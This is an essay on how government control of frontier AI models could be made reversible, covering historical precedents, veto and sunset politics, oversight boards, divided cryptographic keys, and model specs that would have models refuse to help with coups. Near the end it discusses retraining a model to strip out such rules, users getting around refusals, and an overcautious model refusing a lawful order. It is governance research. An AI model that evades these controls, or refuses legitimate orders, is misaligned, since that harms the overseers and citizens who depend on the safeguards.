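In October 1945 the Truman administration backed a War Department bill that would have kept atomic energy closely tied to the military. The bill would also have made it hard for a president to dismiss the officials in charge, and Truman privately withdrew his support. U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) instead gave a five-member civilian commission ownership of the bomb plants, the nuclear material and the weapons. Representative Clare Boothe Luce said many members were torn between dislike of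 the commission's "vast dictatorial domestic powers" and fear for national security.

The Atomic Energy Commission took over the US atomic programme from the Army on 1 January 1947, nearly 17 months after the bombing of Hiroshima. The transfer moved control from soldiers to civilians but kept it within the state, and it changed the work less than its supporters had hoped. *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck, 1983), an official history, records that military programmes took most of the commission's time and money for two decades. The president had to approve weapons production every year and could order the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces.

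Congress created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to watch the commission. It had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five from each house could belong to the same party. The commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". The committee averaged about 20 staff, when the usual limit for a congressional committee in 1946 was ten. Its members had access to information that was hard to get elsewhere in Congress. When Senator Stuart Symington joined in 1971, he had spent 18 years on the Senate's Armed Services Committee without learning how many atomic weapons the country had or where they were.

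The committee was well informed but not sceptical. Its members were committed to nuclear power, supported building the hydrogen bomb and guarded their secrets from the rest of Congress. By 1976 the campaign group Common Cause was calling it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and Congress abolished the committee the next year.

The US government gave up its monopoly on nuclear power in stages. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the Atomic Energy Commission could license a civilian use only after it had sent Congress a report and waited 90 days. In 1954 Congress let companies own reactors but not the fuel. In 1964 it let them own the fuel too, and required the government to stop leasing it to power companies by mid-1973, 27 years after the original act (U.S. Congress, 1964). The companies still needed licences, and Johnson (1964) said in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private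 Ownership of Nuclear Materials* that the government would keep "the necessary control".

Congress opened the nuclear industry to private companies once the government had less need for its monopoly. An experimental reactor had produced electricity in 1951, and by 1954 the government had enough uranium for its weapons. Companies also had some experience from running the Atomic Energy Commission's plants under contract. Foreign policy mattered too. In *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, Eisenhower (1954) welcomed the chance to give allies information they needed for their defence.

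The US government kept control of its nuclear weapons. When the Soviet test of 1949 ended the American monopoly, the government responded by expanding its arsenal and developing a more powerful bomb. Every president since Truman has inherited nuclear weapons and kept them.

### Steel, 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers announced a strike that would begin on April 9. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), President Truman believed that stopping steel production would immediately endanger the country's defence, because almost all weapons needed steel. On April 8 he ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running them for the government.

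Truman could instead have used the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 to delay the strike for 80 days, but Congress had passed the act over his veto and, as Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains, people saw it as hostile to workers.

The steel companies sued at once. A government lawyer argued that the seizure rested on the president's inherent powers rather than any statute, according to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Judge David Pine ruled against Truman within three weeks. The Supreme Court agreed, six to three, on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure. Truman returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

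Justice Robert Jackson wrote the opinion that later courts have relied on most. He argued that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. He put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had provided other ways to deal with strikes.

The justices ended Truman's seizure of the steel mills in the middle of a war, whereas in 2026 the D.C. Circuit cited a military conflict when it refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon systems. However, Defense Secretary Hegseth relied on laws passed by Congress, while Truman relied on none. The steel precedent would therefore apply to a president who seized an AI company without a statute, but might not apply to one who used a broadly worded statute.

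### Encryption, 1993

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. In April 1993, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* announced the Clipper chip, which would scramble telephone calls but let police with legal authorisation unscramble them.

Each chip contained a permanent key that could unlock every call made on that phone. Two agencies would each hold one part of a copy of this key. During a call, the chip transmitted its serial number and a locked copy of the key for that call. An officer with a wiretap order would use the serial number to request both parts of the permanent key, combine them and unlock the conversation.

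Splitting the key protected people from one corrupt official or one burglary, but much less from a president, because both parts went to the executive branch. The White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) named the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, and a division of the Treasury as the holders. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (1994), which campaigns for digital rights, complained that the administration wouldn't reconsider this choice. Officials later told the Senate that they were considering organisations outside the Cabinet departments. A court would have been a more independent key holder, since a president can't dismiss a judge.

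Clipper failed mainly because nobody had to use it. By early 1996, AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 phones from the product line that included the chip, and some of those didn't contain it, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Government customers bought most of the models whose only encryption was Clipper. Other buyers had good reasons to choose something else. The encryption method was secret, so their own experts couldn't check it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, also found a way to use the chip without giving the police access.

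The government had more success with its own staff. The National Security Agency sought 750,000 computer cards with the same key system for a Defense Department messaging network. The National Research Council cites legal advice that forcing private citizens to use Clipper would have required a new law.

With Clipper, therefore, the government failed to gain control rather than giving it up. Buyers could reject the chip because they had alternatives, which customers of a single state AI project would lack.

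### What made control reversible

An end date helped even when it didn't work as planned. Because railway control had a time limit, McAdoo had to ask Congress for an extension, while the owners only had to wait. The 1946 nuclear act had no end date, so supporters of private ownership had to win new laws in 1954 and 1964. The end date can't fully explain why government control lasted 26 months for railways and 18 years for nuclear fuel, because nuclear fuel is more dangerous than a railway and had no established civilian industry. The railway time limit also depended on a treaty, which a fixed calendar date would have avoided.

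The railways and steel mills were easier to hand back because their private owners still existed. The companies still had managers, workers and shareholders, and could go to court for their property or compensation. Plutonium plants had no prewar owners who could demand them back.

American AI developers would begin in the same position as the railway companies, but the government would find it harder to keep a promise to return their property in "as good repair". After 26 months of government control, a locomotive could still pull a train, but a frontier model would be far behind the newest ones. To restore a developer's old position, the government would also have to give back computing power, let researchers leave the project, and perhaps let them share what they had learned there.

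The court in the steel case could act quickly because the seizure was public and the companies could challenge it right away. If officials secretly ordered a developer to hand over its weights, the company might be the only party outside government that knew, and it might choose not to sue in order to keep its government contracts. Courts are also less useful when Congress has authorised the control. The railway owners could ask judges for more money, but they got their railways back from Congress and the president.

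A legislature needs its own information to decide whether the state still needs control. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had such information, and Congress used the committee's expertise when it opened the nuclear industry to private companies. But the committee's record shows that well-informed members can still favour the programme they oversee. Sharing the information with sceptical members and other committees might have helped, but more people would then have known the secrets.

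The government's own needs may matter more than any of these conditions. Wilson didn't need to run the railways after the war, and by 1954 the government could spare uranium for civilian use. Truman wanted the steel mills only until the labour dispute was over. None of these cases shows that Congress or a court could take a technology away from a president determined to keep it.

### How AI differs

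After returning a model's weights, a government may still have a copy, which could not happen with a railway. The 1920 act let the president inspect the railway companies' property and records until everyone had settled their accounts. The companies had much less need to inspect government property, because they could count what came back. AI developers could not rule out a remaining copy that way, so they would need a right to search government computers.

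The Clipper keys are a closer match for model weights. A chip's key was permanent, so an official who secretly kept both parts of it could keep unlocking calls after the legal authority to do so had ended. The owner could protect future calls by buying another phone, but not calls the official had already recorded. A developer has no similar way to prevent future uses of a copied model.

Officials could also allow peaceful uses of nuclear material by limiting the quantity they supplied. The 1946 act let the commission supply researchers and hospitals with amounts too small to make a weapon. A frontier model's weights can't be divided this way, because the same file serves both harmless and dangerous uses.

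Finally, AI might replace the officials and soldiers whom a ruler depends on, which none of these earlier technologies could do. Wilson's control of the railways gave him power over the movement of troops and goods, but people still had to drive the trains, and they could refuse. Nuclear weapons can't run a tax office or an election campaign. A president who controlled the only frontier model would therefore have more reason to keep it than Wilson had to keep the railways.

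## What a new government could undo, and what it could not

A new president who wanted to give up control of frontier models could cancel many of the government's legal powers in a day. Statutes and contracts would take longer to undo, and copies of the weights might outlast the president's term.

| Instrument | Who can end it | How fast | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | Same day | Information companies have already reported |
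| Presidential memorandum | The president | Same day | Agency rules and habits based on it |
| Export-control directive | The Commerce Department | Days or weeks | Promises the company made to get it lifted |
| Defense Production Act order | The president; expiry of the act stops most new ones | Same day, or on the expiry date | Contracts already signed |
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote | Months or years | Agencies, buildings and staff |
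| Contract | The agency or the company, under its terms | Days to cancel, months to replace the model | Software and habits built around the model |
| Classification | The president or the agency that imposed it | Same day for a known document | Secrets nobody knew to ask about |
| Equity stake | The agency that holds it, or Congress | Weeks or months | Informal influence over the company |
| Custody of weights | Whoever controls the computers | Minutes for each known copy | Unknown copies |

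Courts can also strike down most of these instruments if they are unlawful, but usually only after someone has sued.

### Orders that end with a signature

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to give the government their safety-test results, notify it of plans to train any model that would take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and describe how they would reduce the model's dangers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

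The duty to report ended at once, but the government kept what companies had already told it. The Commerce Department also kept the AI testing institute it had set up under Biden, and later renamed it CAISI. There was little else to dismantle because, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, Biden's order never made companies run particular tests or report particular capabilities. Revoking the orders behind a national AI project would leave a president with far more to deal with.

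Presidential memoranda are as easy to cancel as executive orders but attract less attention. Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, NSM-25, stayed in force for the first 16 months of Trump's second term. The White House then used a single sentence in NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on military AI, to replace it and its accompanying guidance.

Experts disagree about how much that changed. EPIC described it as removing guardrails. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees "more continuity than change", partly because both memoranda hold commanders responsible for how they use AI. Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, points in the same piece to a change in who tests the models. Biden had sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, while Trump's memorandum has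 the security agencies build their own tests. Both can be right, because a president can keep most of a policy while removing the part outsiders relied on.

A directive with no end date can last for decades. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* cancelled a July 1990 directive on the security of government communications.

The Commerce Department can withdraw an export-control directive just as easily, but companies may have to offer something in return. It lifted the controls on Anthropic's two models after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. A later commerce secretary could release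 the company from its commitments. Until then, Anthropic has a strong reason to keep them, because the department could issue another directive.

### The Defense Production Act's expiry date

The Defense Production Act, which lets a president compel companies to accept government contracts, is due to expire on 11 December 2026. In September the U.S. Congress postponed the expiry from 30 September, in a stopgap law that also funds the government until 11 December. The Senate passed that law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48 (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*).

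With four days left, the two chambers still disagreed about what to do next. Rosenberg (2026), in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*, reported that Senate leaders wanted one large package, while House Republican leaders preferred a separate funding bill. One senator quoted by Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, thought another stopgap lasting until February or March was likely. Congress might extend the act along with the funding, as it did in September.

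Expiry would not cancel everything a president had done under the act. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new "rated" contracts, which suppliers must fill ahead of other orders. But existing contracts continue, and the law firm Haynes Boone thinks agencies can arguably place new orders under those that are open-ended. If a president had used such a contract to reserve most of a cloud company's AI chips for a national project, the project might keep them. Some provisions never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). One protects companies from damages claims when they obey an order under the act.

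Some of the president's strongest powers have expired before. The original act of 1950 let the president requisition private property, set wages and prices, and settle labour disputes. Congress let those powers lapse in 1953, when it renewed only three of the act's seven parts, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. This is one reason a president who wanted to take ownership of an AI company today would probably need another law.

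### Statutes, contracts, secrets and shares

A statute without an end date is harder to undo than an order, because a president who likes it can veto its repeal. Congress can give the president a power with a simple majority in each chamber, but needs two-thirds of each to take it back if the president objects.

Agencies can usually cancel a contract for their own convenience, but replacing the model takes longer. The Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Claude, and it had other suppliers. If a national project had absorbed those suppliers, a new government that cancelled the contract might have nobody else to buy from.

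A president can declassify almost any secret the executive branch has created, but only if they know it exists. New presidents learn about secret programmes from the officials who run them. Those officials might leave something out because they were loyal to the previous government, or because nobody asked.

The government could sell its shares in an AI company within months, although selling a large stake quickly would push down the price. It could still influence the company after the sale. In November 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after President Trump had pressed its board. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) records that both parties demanded to know which officials had been involved and what they had told the board.

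### A successor who wants to give up control

Imagine a national AI project has run for eight years when a new president wins office on a promise to end it. On her first day, she revokes the orders that created it and tells its director to return the models to private companies.

She would then have to find all the copies, which could be on many separate networks after eight years of sharing between agencies. Each agency head could certify that the agency had deleted its copies, but the certificate would be only as reliable as the search. An official might also keep a copy in good faith, for example because an unfinished spy investigation depended on it.

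Secret versions would be harder to find. The project might have trained one for an intelligence agency, without the usual safeguards, and given it a code name that appeared in none of the documents the president's staff had seen. Her staff could ask for a list of every model the project had trained and compare it with records of the project's computing use. A large gap would show that something was missing from the list, but a secret version adapted from an existing model might leave only a small gap, because adapting a model takes much less computing than training a new one.

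To revive private development, the president would need the project's researchers more than its old weights, which would soon be out of date. But she couldn't make the researchers return to their former companies, which would no longer exist. Some would have retired, and others would know classified methods they had promised never to disclose. If she released them from that promise, foreign developers could hire them and learn the methods too.

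There might be no private rivals left to take over the work. Selling the whole project to the highest bidder would turn a state monopoly into a private one. The president could split it into three companies, but each would need its own computers, managers and researchers. The companies would also start with the same models, so a hidden flaw or loyalty in one would probably be in the others.

She might also have good reasons to keep part of the project. If its best model could design a new pathogen, she might not want to give the weights to three companies, let alone publish them. The armed forces might have come to depend on the project too. The government can still choose between suppliers now, but Nguyen already describes it as one of the largest customers of a technology it "cannot easily walk away from".

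The president might therefore keep most of her promise and still leave office with the military holding the most dangerous models. She could make the project harder to revive by selling its data centres, because the next president would need money and time to replace them.

### A successor who uses the power differently

The founders of a national project can't control how later governments interpret its purpose. Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to keep the armed forces supplied. Biden used it to support clean energy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, and the Trump administration has used it for coal and gas.

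Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that Congress put $1 billion into a fund for purchases under the act in 2025, and that the administration has since set aside up to $425 million for upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants and $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York. The administration announced the pipeline money two weeks before the midterm elections, alongside a Republican congressman in a close race. To make such projects eligible, Trump signed findings that gas capacity and power lines were essential to national defence.

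The Republicans who created the 2025 fund wanted it to support fossil fuels, so officials weren't defying them. The administration can also argue that bases and weapons factories need reliable energy. But two presidents have now used the same broad words for opposite energy policies, and neither needed Congress to rewrite the act's purpose.

A national AI project could drift in the same way. Suppose its founders allowed the government to use its models only for "national security", meaning defence against foreign states. Without changing the charter, a later president could sign a finding that leaks to the press threatened national security, and have the models search reporters' phone records for their sources. Horowitz warns that accountability rules work only if the people enforcing them respect institutional checks.

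Each new government adds another chance of misuse. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an independent 5% chance of gravely misusing sole control. The chance of at least one grave misuse is then about 10% if the power ends after two governments, and about 40% if it lasts for ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The founders could therefore be right to trust their own government and still create a serious risk by leaving the power to nine others.

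The assumption that the risks are independent treats every election as a fresh start. But a government that used the models to rig the next election could choose its own successor. The chance of at least one misuse would still be 40%, but the consequences would be much worse:

| | Each misuse ends at the next election | The first misuse is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one misuse in ten governments | 40% | 40% |
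| Chance that the tenth government misuses control | 5% | 40% |
| Average number of governments, out of ten, that misuse control | 0.5 | 2.4 |

Governments could also share a weakness. Suppose the project's safeguards have a 50% chance of working perfectly and a 50% chance of failing, which would leave each government with a 10% risk of misuse. The average risk is still 5%, but the chance of at least one misuse in ten governments falls to about 33%, because the misuses are concentrated where the safeguards fail. Nobody knows the real figures, and governments might learn from a near miss. But someone who accepts the founders' plan because the yearly risk looks small should also ask whether voters could still remove a government that had misused the models.

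### A president who resists Congress

On 3 January 2027, Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress and gain the power to subpoena documents and testimony. Suppose that President Trump then uses compulsory contracts to merge the leading developers into one project, and that most members of Congress want to stop him.

Democrats in Congress could pass a bill against it, but Trump could veto the bill. If every member voted, an override would take 290 of 435 votes in the House and 67 of 100 in the Senate. Dorf (2026) notes in *What Can Congressional Democrats Accomplish While Trump Has a Veto?* that Democrats will be short of this in both chambers. They would need Republican support, which Dorf thinks is possible on a few issues because Trump is a weakened president in his final term. Several Republicans have already opposed him over Nvidia.

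Congress has more power over a law that is about to expire, because a president can't veto a refusal to renew it. If the Defense Production Act were about to expire, a majority in either chamber could block its renewal. If the outgoing Congress extends the act only until spring, the new one could soon let it lapse. A pending House bill would extend it by five years, and if that became law before January, the new Congress would lose this option.

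The project would also need money, which the government can't lawfully spend without an appropriation from Congress. Congress can be specific about how money is used. The September stopgap law, for example, bars the Pentagon from using the money to start any project that had no funding in the previous year. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, but a procedure called reconciliation lets a simple majority pass some budget measures. The president could still veto a budget that excluded the project. That might shut down parts of the government, and each side would then try to blame the other.

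Trump could get around some of these limits. The Defense Production Act fund that Congress created in 2025 remains available until 30 September 2027. A merged project might also need little public money if its companies paid for their computers by selling their models.

Congress could subpoena officials to help find out what the project was doing, but they could resist. If Congress held them in contempt for refusing, the Justice Department, which answers to the president, would decide whether to prosecute. Dorf adds that Trump could promise pardons, which would also protect officials from prosecution under the next government.

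Congress can go to court instead. House Democrats did so several times after winning the chamber in 2018, according to Arnold & Porter's *The Midterm Elections Are Coming* (2026). A federal law lets the Senate sue to enforce its subpoenas, but not against executive officials acting in their official capacity. The Senate could still sue private companies, so senators might learn more about the project from the developers than from the Pentagon. The House has no equivalent law, and courts haven't settled whether it can sue without one. In 2019 the House subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel, Don McGahn, who didn't testify until more than two years later, when Trump was out of office.

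Suing over the project itself would be harder. Individual members of Congress usually can't sue a president over a policy. A whole chamber sometimes can, but Dorf thinks it would have to show that the president had taken over one of Congress's powers, not just broken a statute. In 2020 an appeals court let the House sue over money Trump had spent on a border wall without its approval. The Supreme Court later set that ruling aside because Trump had left office, but Dorf expects courts to follow the appeals court's reasoning.

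Either chamber of Congress might be able to sue if Trump paid for the merger with money Congress had refused him. If he instead stretched the meaning of the Defense Production Act, one of the developers would probably have to sue, and it might choose not to in order to keep its contracts.

A court order also depends on people to enforce it. The US marshals who do this are part of the Justice Department, so a president determined to ignore the courts could tell the marshals not to act. The House could impeach him, but removing him would take a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

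### Control that lapses by accident

People who worry about foreign attacks have the opposite concern, that control might end too easily. Congress often misses its own deadlines for renewing laws. The Defense Production Act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. A warrantless surveillance power expired in June 2026, and Congress had not renewed it by 7 December.

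The September law made this problem worse by setting several measures to expire on the same date. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported that it also extended a 2015 law that encourages companies to share information about cyberattacks, but only until 11 December. A single failure to agree could therefore interrupt the government's funding, its emergency powers over industry and the help it gets from companies in spotting intruders. If a national AI project's funding expired on the same date, its guards and security engineers might have to work without pay while foreign spying continued.

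Frequent policy changes also make it hard for developers to plan. In less than three years, the federal government went from compulsory reporting to none, and then to voluntary testing. A data centre that can keep out a foreign state takes years to build, and a company may put off the expense if it expects the next president to change the security rules.

Nguyen wants Congress to write the main parts of NSPM-11 into law, including its ban on unlawful surveillance of Americans, so that they don't depend on one president. A later president would then find it harder to remove the memorandum's limits on the government, but also harder to give up the powers it contains. Congress could avoid the second problem by giving the powers an expiry date and making only the limits permanent.

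## Designs that would let control be taken back

Besides expiry dates, researchers have proposed several ways to make state control of AI reversible. Some designs would split control among people who have to agree, some would build limits into the models, and some would keep other developers ready to take over. A useful design has to work even if a later government is worse than the one that adopted it, and even if a leader refuses to leave office. It also has to let officials act fast in a real emergency, which is difficult because safeguards against bad leaders often slow down good ones too.

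### Power that lapses unless Congress renews it

Congress could authorize a national AI project for two years or until it repeals the law. The president would start with the same powers either way. With the two-year limit, 218 of the 435 House members could end the project by declining to renew it. If the law had no end date and the president vetoed its repeal, ending the project would take 290 House members and two-thirds of the Senate.

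In a June 2026 case about federal agencies, Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that Congress may need a veto-proof majority to take back powers it has given them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

The Defense Production Act has had a sunset clause since 1950, and Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals by Congress. Renewal seems routine, but the 1953 deadline gave Congress an easy chance to drop the president's power to requisition property.

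A law's expiry date doesn't limit how long a president can use a particular power between renewals. A bill that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published in March would add such a limit to the Defense Production Act. The president could control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for up to a year, and for up to 180 more days after personally reporting to Congress that national defence required it. If AI chips counted as such a material, a president could reserve them for a national project for about 18 months. Congress couldn't refuse the extension, because it would require only a report. A stricter version would require a vote in Congress and stop the president from starting a new period straight afterwards.

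Software can outlast the law that authorised it. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) warn in *The Digital Gorilla* that AI systems introduced in a crisis, such as contact-tracing apps, become routine for governments. They want sunset clauses that shut down the systems themselves, and review boards that can revoke permission sooner. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly propose that each AI agent have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date, after which it would stop unless someone renewed it.

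If the law expires after two years, a worse successor would inherit at most two years of power and would then have to ask Congress for more. The law would be much less effective against a leader who controlled both chambers or ignored the expiry date. In an emergency, the main danger is that the law could lapse when nobody wanted it to. Congress could reduce that danger by letting guards and security engineers keep working, and software repairs continue, for six months after the expiry date, while training and new uses stopped.

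### A board that has to approve each step

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give a civilian board of technical experts legal power over a national project. Before the project trained a larger model, used one internally or connected one to new systems, its engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step was safe. The project could go ahead only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

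Two American nuclear bodies are the models for this board. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can inspect weapons plants and require the Energy Department to reply to its recommendations, but can't require the department to follow them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can make binding rules for power stations. Each has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms.

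Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to technical safety, partly to keep it from gaining too much power itself. But a model that passes every safety test can still be used to search opposition donors' tax records. To prevent that, Congress would have to give this board, or another one, the power to refuse partisan uses.

The board would also depend on staff to report problems. Some government agencies have dissent channels that only pass complaints upwards. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process, in which a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, has to resolve the dispute. In the AI project, a surrogate could argue the case to keep the employee anonymous. An engineer could use this channel to report a copy of a model missing from the official list, which would help a new president trying to find every copy.

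Existing law might not protect that engineer. It covers contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, which is hard to prove when experts dispute the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. It is unclear whether current whistleblower law covers the use of dissent channels.

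### Whether the president can dismiss the board

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest testing a supervisor's independence by asking "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension." The answer changed for American boards nine months after Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, when the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president may dismiss, without giving a reason, members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law.

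FTC commissioners serve seven-year terms, and Congress had allowed a president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 because their service didn't fit his priorities. The Supreme Court's majority argued that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone so that voters know whom to blame, and that officials who use this power must therefore answer to the president. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected the commissioners. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the ruling upset more than a century of law and practice.

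The ruling applies directly only to the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service thinks the president can probably now fire the members of dozens of similar bodies at will. Under the Court's test, an agency uses executive power when it enforces a law against private parties. A board that told AI companies what they could train would be doing that. A board inside a government project would direct the executive branch's own work, so its members would probably have an even weaker claim to protection from being fired.

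The justices left room for offices that have no executive power, so Congress might still be able to protect members of an advisory board from dismissal. But a board needs the power to stop a project to restrain a president, and that power would probably let the president dismiss its members.

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, is an exception. On the same day, the justices refused 5–4 to let Trump remove one of its governors, Lisa Cook, while her lawsuit continued (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The exception rests partly on a tradition of independent central banking dating from the country's early years, which an AI board would lack.

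Congress can still write voting rules that make dismissals less useful. Suppose a five-seat board has three members from the president's party and two from the opposition, and the law requires four votes to approve a training run. If the president dismissed both opposition members, the remaining three would be one vote short. If the law instead required four-fifths of the members present, those three could approve the run on their own.

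Limiting how many members can come from one party doesn't guarantee the opposition any seats. Cooley's *Supreme Court Expands Presidential Authority Over Independent Federal Agencies* gives the example of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. No party may hold more than three of its five seats, but it had three Republicans and no Democrats. The Supreme Court's ruling didn't strike down such limits, but Morgan Lewis expects challenges to them and to fixed terms in *US Supreme Court Reshapes Independent Agency Removals, Carves Out Fed* (2026).

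A president could also leave the board without enough members to vote, as Trump did to the National Labor Relations Board, which couldn't decide cases for most of 2025. An AI project that needed its board's approval for each step would then legally have to stop, but the board couldn't halt a project that was allowed to continue until it voted otherwise. Hastings-Woodhouse's requirement of approval in advance is therefore safer against a bad president, but it could also delay a model that hospitals urgently needed to defend their networks.

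### Dividing the keys

Multi-party authorisation would require more than one party to approve unlocking the weights or starting a very large training run. Forethought suggests it for models without safeguards, and Rosenbacke and colleagues want irreversible decisions to require two keys. Forethought also suggests sending orders to military AI through several officials, and perhaps letting a judge veto the orders.

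A project could encrypt its weights and divide the key among five people so that any three could rebuild it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. The key is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person receives one point on the curve. Three points determine the parabola and therefore the key. Infinitely many parabolas pass through any two points, so two people learn nothing about the key. The project could also set its computers to block any training run above a certain size unless three people had signed it.

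Suppose each of the five key holders has a 20% chance, an invented figure, of falling under the control of someone who wants to misuse the model. If these chances are independent, the chance that exactly three fall is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or about 5.1%. Adding the chances for four and five gives about 5.8%. The risk with a single key holder would be 20%, so dividing the key removes most of it in this example.

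That benefit depends on who chooses the holders. If one president appoints at least three of the five and those appointees fall together, the risk is 20% again, because three are enough. With two presidential appointees who fall together and three independent holders, the risk is about 10%.

The same rule can block a justified action. Imagine that attackers are shutting down hospitals, and the locked model could find the flaw they are using. If each holder independently has a 20% chance of being unreachable or wrongly refusing, the project will fail to get three approvals about 6% of the time. Changing the number of keys reduces one danger and increases the other:

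| Keys needed, out of five | Chance that captured holders can act | Chance that a justified action fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 6% | 6% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

A project could therefore require more keys for some decisions than for others. Publishing the weights can't be undone, so it might need four keys, while a search for flaws in hospital software might need two. Stopping a training run should be easier still. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt one through a single colleague on duty, and would require more senior approval for a longer pause. The president could also order a halt. A saboteur could abuse this power, but an unnecessary hour-long pause does little damage.

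Permission to use the model in an emergency could also be brief. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, and a project could limit emergency use the same way. For example, two holders might unlock the model for 72 hours, with a full record of what it did. But 72 hours is long enough to copy the weights or break into a rival party's computers, so the permission would also have to forbid copying and limit the model to a particular task.

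Key holders also have to be easy to reach. In 1959 the American government set up CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting it for warnings about dangerous models, and a similar system could reach key holders.

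A president might replace key holders who worked for the executive branch, so some should work outside it. A federal judge is a natural choice because judges already approve search warrants, and a judge would have been a natural choice for the Clipper keys too. A member of Congress would be harder to justify legally, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one chamber can't veto executive action by itself.

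Keys protect a locked file much better than a running model. Once three people have unlocked the weights, whoever controls the computers may be able to copy them. A leader who refused to leave office might already have the model running. Keys would then matter only if the computers needed new approval every week or month to keep running it, and the leader could not replace the hardware that checked for that approval.

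### Rules inside the model

Forethought also proposes training the models to follow the law. The models would refuse to help anyone stage a coup, get around a project's security or plant a hidden loyalty in another model. Government models would also refuse work meant to benefit a political party.

Developers would write these rules into a model spec, a document describing how a model should behave, and train the model to follow it. Several independent groups would then try to make the model break the rules. Software would check requests as they arrived, and reviewers would later search the records for patterns. An official might have a good reason to ask for a list of election workers, or whether a particular person has debts, but a reviewer who saw the same official look up the debts of every election worker would have reason to investigate. Forethought would also have models alert independent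 bodies if someone asked for help with a coup.

Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, though users still find ways around this. Rules against helping with coups are less developed, partly because some of the steps that would help a coup are legal. A disputed election would be a hard case. A president who lost might claim fraud and order a model to prepare for another term. A model trained to obey court rulings could refuse once a court had ruled against the president, but before then it would have to choose between the president's claim and the opponent's. A very cautious model might also refuse a lawful order during an attack.

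A worse successor who controlled the weights could retrain the model to drop these rules, so the rules would offer more protection if retraining also needed several keys. Forethought suggests putting different teams in charge of different stages of development, so that no single team could change a model from start to finish.

If the rules are public, outsiders can at least see when a government changes them. Forethought wants developers to publish their model specs and report how well their models follow them. Specs for military systems would be published in redacted form, with the full text available to several oversight bodies. Some developers already publish their specs. As Rosenbacke and colleagues note, Anthropic's spec states that its models must never resist being shut down, which leaves open who may shut them down. A state project could publish one spec and use a model trained on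 another, so outsiders would also need enough access to test the model.

Forethought hoped that limits in contracts would last because a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. In 2026, the Pentagon got around Anthropic's terms by turning to other suppliers. A government that owned its models would have no supplier's terms to follow.

### Fingerprints of the weights

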